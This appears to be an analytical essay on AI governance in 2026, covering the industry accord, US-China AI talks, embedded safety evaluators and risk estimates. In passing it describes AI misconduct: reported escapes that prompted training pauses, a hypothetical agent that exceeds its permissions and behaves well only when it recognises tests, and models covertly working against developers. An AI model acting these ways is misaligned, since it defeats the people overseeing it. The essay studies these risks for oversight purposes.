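The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when officials met its signatories: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

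OpenAI and Anthropic already did much of what the accord calls for. It could make more difference at Meta and xAI, which both received a D in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. An auditor at either company might find a fault that leads the board to delay a model. Until something like that happens, there is no evidence that the accord has changed the models companies build, though it has changed their promises.

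The FTC may have more influence because it can act without new legislation. Baker Botts expects the FTC's investigation to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. A company that exaggerated its safeguards could then face legal consequences. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. He is a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the beginning of February 2027.

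### Washington and Beijing

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a channel for their countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

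The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent's version would substantially extend the 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither account explains how one country could verify the other's compliance.

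None of this has changed what any developer does, but an alert channel can still be useful without restraining anyone. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 removed no weapons, but their leaders used it to avoid misunderstandings during the 1967 Middle East war.

American export controls have had a more definite effect on companies. Even with a licence, Nvidia cannot sell China any chip more advanced than its H200. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. These rules cost Nvidia sales and limit what Chinese developers can use. Neither Nvidia nor those developers would have accepted this voluntarily, so the rules meet the test better than anything in the dialogue. But their main purpose is to preserve an American lead. They may slow Chinese developers without making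 either side more careful, and they give China a reason to build its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips.

### Restraint without a solution, or restraint after the fact?

On a favourable reading, events in 2026 refute the strongest form of the prerequisite claim. Nobody had solved alignment, yet developers stopped valuable training, found holes in their defences and repaired them. OpenAI withheld dangerous functions from most customers and abandoned a model that was nearly ready. Monitoring and sandboxes gave the company enough information to act, and its own rules gave staff a reason and a procedure for doing so. Partial technical progress and governance worked together, as supporters of early governance expect.

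The pauses can also be read less favourably. Most of them followed harm to outsiders or an escape, so they could not have helped if the first serious incident had been irreversible. The companies decided when to end them, and no public authority had to approve the restart. Stopping also delayed the companies by only weeks, and nobody knows whether they would stop for two years while a rival continued.

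The first reading is right that restraint is possible before alignment is solved. The limits on Astra and the cancelled release show that it can sometimes come before any harm occurs. The second reading is right that the developers were in control. Public authorities asked questions, opened offices and set deadlines, but the developers made the decisions that changed frontier development in 2026.

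OpenAI's two pauses in training lasted only about 25 days in all. In the earlier race between success and catastrophe, success came first 33.3 per cent of the time without any governance. Even if the pauses had removed the danger from every developer in the world for those 25 days, while alignment research continued at full speed, that chance would have risen only to 33.6 per cent.

Repairs can help much more. If those made during the pauses permanently reduced the yearly danger by a tenth, the chance would rise to 35.7 per cent, a gain about ten times as large. The tenth is a guess, but OpenAI's tests suggest that one of the most useful repairs was applying its existing product safeguards to internal work. A law or a company rule could have required that before July, without any advance in alignment.

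## How should the work be divided between technical researchers and policy actors?

A rule requiring OpenAI to monitor its internal agents before July would have had to specify how good the monitoring must be. Engineers can measure what share of breaches a monitor misses, but they have no special authority to decide how many misses are acceptable, because that depends on who would be hurt and how valuable the agents are to everyone else.

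Most decisions about AI mix technical and political questions. Researchers can estimate how likely a failure is, how much damage it would do, and how sure they are. How much risk is acceptable, who should bear it, and whose values count are political questions. Knowing how to train a model doesn't give anyone a better claim to answer them.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't leave all value judgments to other people. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, since they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do.

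Jeffrey's reply is good advice for people who test AI. If they report "between one and four escapes in 1,000 runs" rather than "safe", they leave the decision to others. But researchers still have to make some value judgements. An evaluator with six weeks has to choose which dangers to test for, and an engineer who makes a monitor more sensitive accepts more false alarms to catch more breaches. Legislators can't supervise every such choice, so researchers should at least publish the ones that could change the result.

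### From a test result to a release

Suppose a company wants to sell an agent that maintains other firms' software, and customers would give it a million tasks a month. In 3,000 tests, the agent exceeded its permissions six times. A monitor catches nine in ten of these actions. About one in a hundred of the actions it misses harms someone who isn't a customer.

| Question | Who should answer it | Answer in this case |
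|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent exceed its permissions in tests? | The developer's engineers | 0.2% of tasks, with a 95% confidence range of 0.07% to 0.44% |
| Do the tests reflect real use? | An independent evaluator | Not fully; the agent recognises a quarter of the tests and behaves well in those, so the real rate is nearer 0.27% |
| How much harm would follow? | Security specialists | About 2.7 damaging incidents a month |
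| How much harm to outsiders is acceptable? | The legislature, in advance | One incident a month |
| Who pays for the damage? | The legislature and the courts | The developer |
| Does the release meet the limit? | A regulator | Not at a million tasks a month |
| Is a smaller release worth selling? | The company's board | Yes |

On the best estimate, the regulator could authorise about 375,000 tasks a month. At the upper end of the engineers' range, a million tasks would cause 5.8 incidents, so the regulator could authorise only about 170,000 a month. The lower figure better protects outsiders but makes customers wait. The legislature should also decide which figure the law uses, because statistics can't settle that choice. The engineers and the evaluator should do more testing, which would bring the two figures closer together.

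With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answered nearly all of these questions itself.

### The public institutes

Britain and the United States each have a public body that could answer the question about tests. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025. Both are funded by taxpayers and were set up to test models that developers share voluntarily, but neither was given the power to block a release.

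Companies' voluntary sharing of models with government institutes was uneven from the start. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept their 2023 promise to the British institute by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was uncertain whether it had also shared them before launch. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute that August. Haven also doubted that a government agency could recruit the best researchers, some of whom earned nearly $1 million a year in industry.

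The institutes can still get a product changed by finding flaws in it. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent could reach, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But OpenAI wanted those flaws fixed as much as CAISI did. If CAISI had concluded from its tests that the product should be withdrawn, it could only have advised OpenAI to withdraw it.

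### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in evaluators who are supposed to see much more than a finished model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They would observe training, follow the decisions behind a release and talk to staff.

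Anthropic's first partner was the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. In October Anthropic added METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute redactions.

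SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has a more limited role than some other evaluators. It is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. That would help the public judge a release, but Anthropic still decides whether to go ahead with it.

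### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details in this table come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Reported limits |
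|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may question and can withhold some information |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of scores | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR itself had proposed |
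| Goodfire | Models during training, with tools for inspecting their internal workings | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thought it clearly fell short of the pledge.

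Access to staff matters because employees know which questions an outsider has failed to ask. Before the agreements, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, interviews with staff will reveal less than they should.

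So two months after the pledges, Anthropic had come close to keeping its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had started several narrower investigations.

### Who pays, and who sees the evidence?

METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment from the developers it assesses, although the developers do give it access and tokens (units of model use), according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. The two companies have also had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

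Financial auditors had the same problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also set up a public board to inspect auditors, funded mainly by a levy on listed companies. A similar levy on AI developers could pay for evaluators chosen by a public body. METR's arrangement avoids fees, but METR still needs the developer's permission for access.

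Even an evaluator with full access to the evidence may not be able to share it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, began before the September pledge and was separate from it. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said that publishing exactly what was speeding up research might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks.

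That is a reasonable excuse for withholding evidence from the public, but a weaker one for withholding it from a government. A public institute could read the full version in confidence and tell legislators whether the published conclusion follows from it. The institute would need security that can protect the material and staff able to disagree with the developer.

### How the division fails

The division of work breaks down when developers judge themselves, when officials demand tests that nobody has invented, or when researchers present a judgement about acceptable risk as a measurement.

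Anthropic's August risk report is an example of self-assessment. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even if the company was being honest, it had an interest in how its uncertain estimate sounded, and the public learned of the uncertainty because an outsider had read both versions.

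Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Researchers haven't yet developed all the methods this requires. Standard tests exist for some skills, but more than a year after the requirement took effect, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there were no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. She thinks it is too early to talk of auditing and verifying, since companies don't yet make standard claims that an auditor could check. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results become less accurate as evaluators move from one model to whole systems and groups of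 agents.

But waiting for the science could take decades. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggested that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with products. He wanted critics to focus less on the rigor of the first version and more on how often the company revised it and whether the company answered the questions it had left open. This approach, like OpenAI's practice of turning failures into new tests, works only if the first failures are small. A legislature that adopted it would also need to stop companies from weakening commitments whenever they became inconvenient.

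A well-documented case of a value judgement being presented as a finding comes from nuclear power. In 1975 a study for the American nuclear regulator, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a serious reactor accident. Its executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with other risks, including being killed by a meteorite. The comparison implied that people should accept reactors, but the calculations couldn't establish that, because people may reasonably object more to a risk that a company imposes on them than to a natural one. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study had understated its uncertainty and that the summary described the study poorly. The regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

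AI developers now rate the risk of catastrophe as "low" or "very low". But a one-in-10,000 chance is low for a business risk and high for the destruction of a city. If developers gave a range of probabilities, even a wide one, other people could judge whether the risk is low for the harm involved.

### How many people do this work?

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 full-time-equivalent people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on the non-technical side, which includes governance. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so by his count the gap had halved. These are rough counts from lists of organisations and predate the hiring that followed the incidents of 2026. *The AI Doc*, a film that Tom's Guide cites, puts the number of people focused on AI safety below 200, compared with more than 20,000 working on AGI. The two estimates probably define safety work differently, but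 the field is very small by either count.

Money is harder to divide because some of it serves both fields. Evaluation, for example, can help engineers fix a model and help officials restrict it. Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment in evaluation would come to at least $400 million a year if they spread it evenly.

The counts are only a weak reason to prefer one field. Suppose each field's output grows with the logarithm of its size, so that every doubling adds the same amount. One more person then adds 1/600 of a unit to technical safety or 1/500 to governance. If a unit is worth the same in both fields, the extra person adds 20 per cent more in governance. But a recruit who is twice as good at technical work as at governance would still add more in technical safety.

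### What does governance research produce?

According to Dafoe, counting papers is a poor way to compare the fields. He thinks research matters because it supplies assets that help someone, such as a chief executive, a general or a diplomat, make a good decision later. These assets include written answers, the researchers' expertise, reputation and contacts, and the junior people they train and place. In 2020 he estimated that everything besides the written answers accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research. He thought written results mattered more in technical safety, but still made up less than half of its value.

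Dafoe argues that the field should prepare experts who can adapt when the moment comes and whom the people in power already trust, because nobody can write the right plan years ahead. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his work helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on spies, misunderstandings and personalities that no early plan could have covered. The most serious proposal owed much to the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer, but Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly.

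The 80 per cent figure is Dafoe's personal guess, made while he was building such a field. He also says that written products matter more once a problem becomes urgent and well defined. Some problems had reached that point by late 2026, when companies needed written standards for embedded evaluators and regulators needed a written test for safety cases. Expertise still matters most for less settled questions, such as what a treaty between the United States and China should contain.

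### Should everyone back the same strategy?

Maas's *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (2022) lists 14 views of what the field should do, plus a placeholder for one he hasn't thought of. He also maps them by how optimistic each is about technical work and about governance. His one-line descriptions suggest an arrangement like this for six of them, though the placement is an interpretation rather than his own.

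| | More hopeful about governance | Less hopeful about governance |
|---|---|---|
| **More hopeful about technical work** | Coalitional: build advanced AI in a joint programme and share the benefits | Prosaic engineering: improve alignment tools on existing systems and spread them. Partisan: help a trusted developer win the race |
| **Less hopeful about technical work** | Containing: coordinate to delay advanced AI or never build it | Pivotal engineering: prepare to align the first AGI in one attempt, then use it to stop unsafe ones. System-changing: transform society first |

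A commenter warned against using such a table to choose a strategy. Their reason was that a person's strategy is good evidence of how optimistic they are, but several strategies can suit the same level of optimism. Maas weakly prefers a mixture of research, alignment tools, flexible rules, better institutions and a network of advisers. If advanced AI were extremely close and alignment looked achievable, he would switch to policies written specifically for advanced AI and to preparing for one decisive attempt. If alignment looked very unlikely, he would switch to containment. He adds that his background in international law probably biases him towards regulation.

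Combining strategies has limits because some interfere with each other. One group may want to warn ministers openly about AGI while another thinks this will start a race. Supporting one company as the safest can also make it harder to bring its rivals into an agreement.

Governments face a similar choice between three broad strategies. Under cooperative development, national and international rules keep trustworthy developers ahead, and many aligned systems help defend society. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes charge of its laboratories and tries to build aligned AI first. The third strategy is a global moratorium. The best choice depends partly on how hard alignment is and how soon AI could fully replace a remote worker.

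| Alignment | Within 5 years | In 5 to 20 years | After more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if AI is extremely close | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderately hard | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with much stronger checks | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

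Cooperation needs time, and a short deadline gives every country a strong reason to race. If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins the race, so a moratorium that stops it is the only strategy that helps. The comparison assumes that cooperation, strategic advantage and a moratorium are all possible, and that nobody starts with a preference among them. This favours the moratorium, which is the hardest to bring about. For anyone who worries more than most about what the winner would do with its power, it also favours strategic advantage.

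Cooperative development comes out best in five of the nine cells, but the cells aren't equally likely. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests giving more weight to the first column, where cooperation never comes out best. But governments can tighten a cooperative system into a moratorium fairly easily, whereas a country that has been racing will struggle to regain its rivals' trust. No one will know for certain which row applies, because a misaligned system that passed its tests would make alignment look easy.

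Some work is worth doing in every cell. All three strategies need reliable tests of alignment, whether to decide which developers deserve trust, to check that a government's own system is safe to use, or to decide when a moratorium can end. They also need protection against theft of model weights, and officials who can understand a technical report. Verification helps countries enforce shared rules or a moratorium, and helps a country in the lead watch its rivals. Merging a country's laboratories into one project helps mainly with strategic advantage and is hard to undo, so there is good reason to put shared work such as testing and security first while the difficulty of alignment remains unknown.

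### Personal fit and automated research

Most people can't choose freely between technical research and policy work. A lawyer who retrained as an alignment researcher might need years to become useful, while an engineer who joined a ministry could start explaining test results to colleagues almost at once. If CAISI or a state regulator has nobody who can challenge a developer's evidence, an engineer may do more good there than by joining the roughly 600 existing technical researchers. Technical researchers who dislike committees and drafting would probably do more good by staying in research.

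AI may change which skills are scarce. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Those figures come from informal polls and interviews, and the gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that faster individual work speeds up the whole company much less.

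If AI could produce every written result, Dafoe's estimates imply that governance research would keep about 80 per cent of its value and technical safety research somewhat more than half. People would still need to earn the trust of a minister or a rival government. This doesn't mean that technical researchers should leave the field now, because research that AI can speed up may yield a great deal in the next few years, as long as someone directs it towards safety and checks the results.

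Checking is already a bottleneck. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. As automated work grows, evaluators who can spot such errors become more valuable. So do officials who decide in advance what results would stop a release, because faster development leaves less time to argue afterwards.
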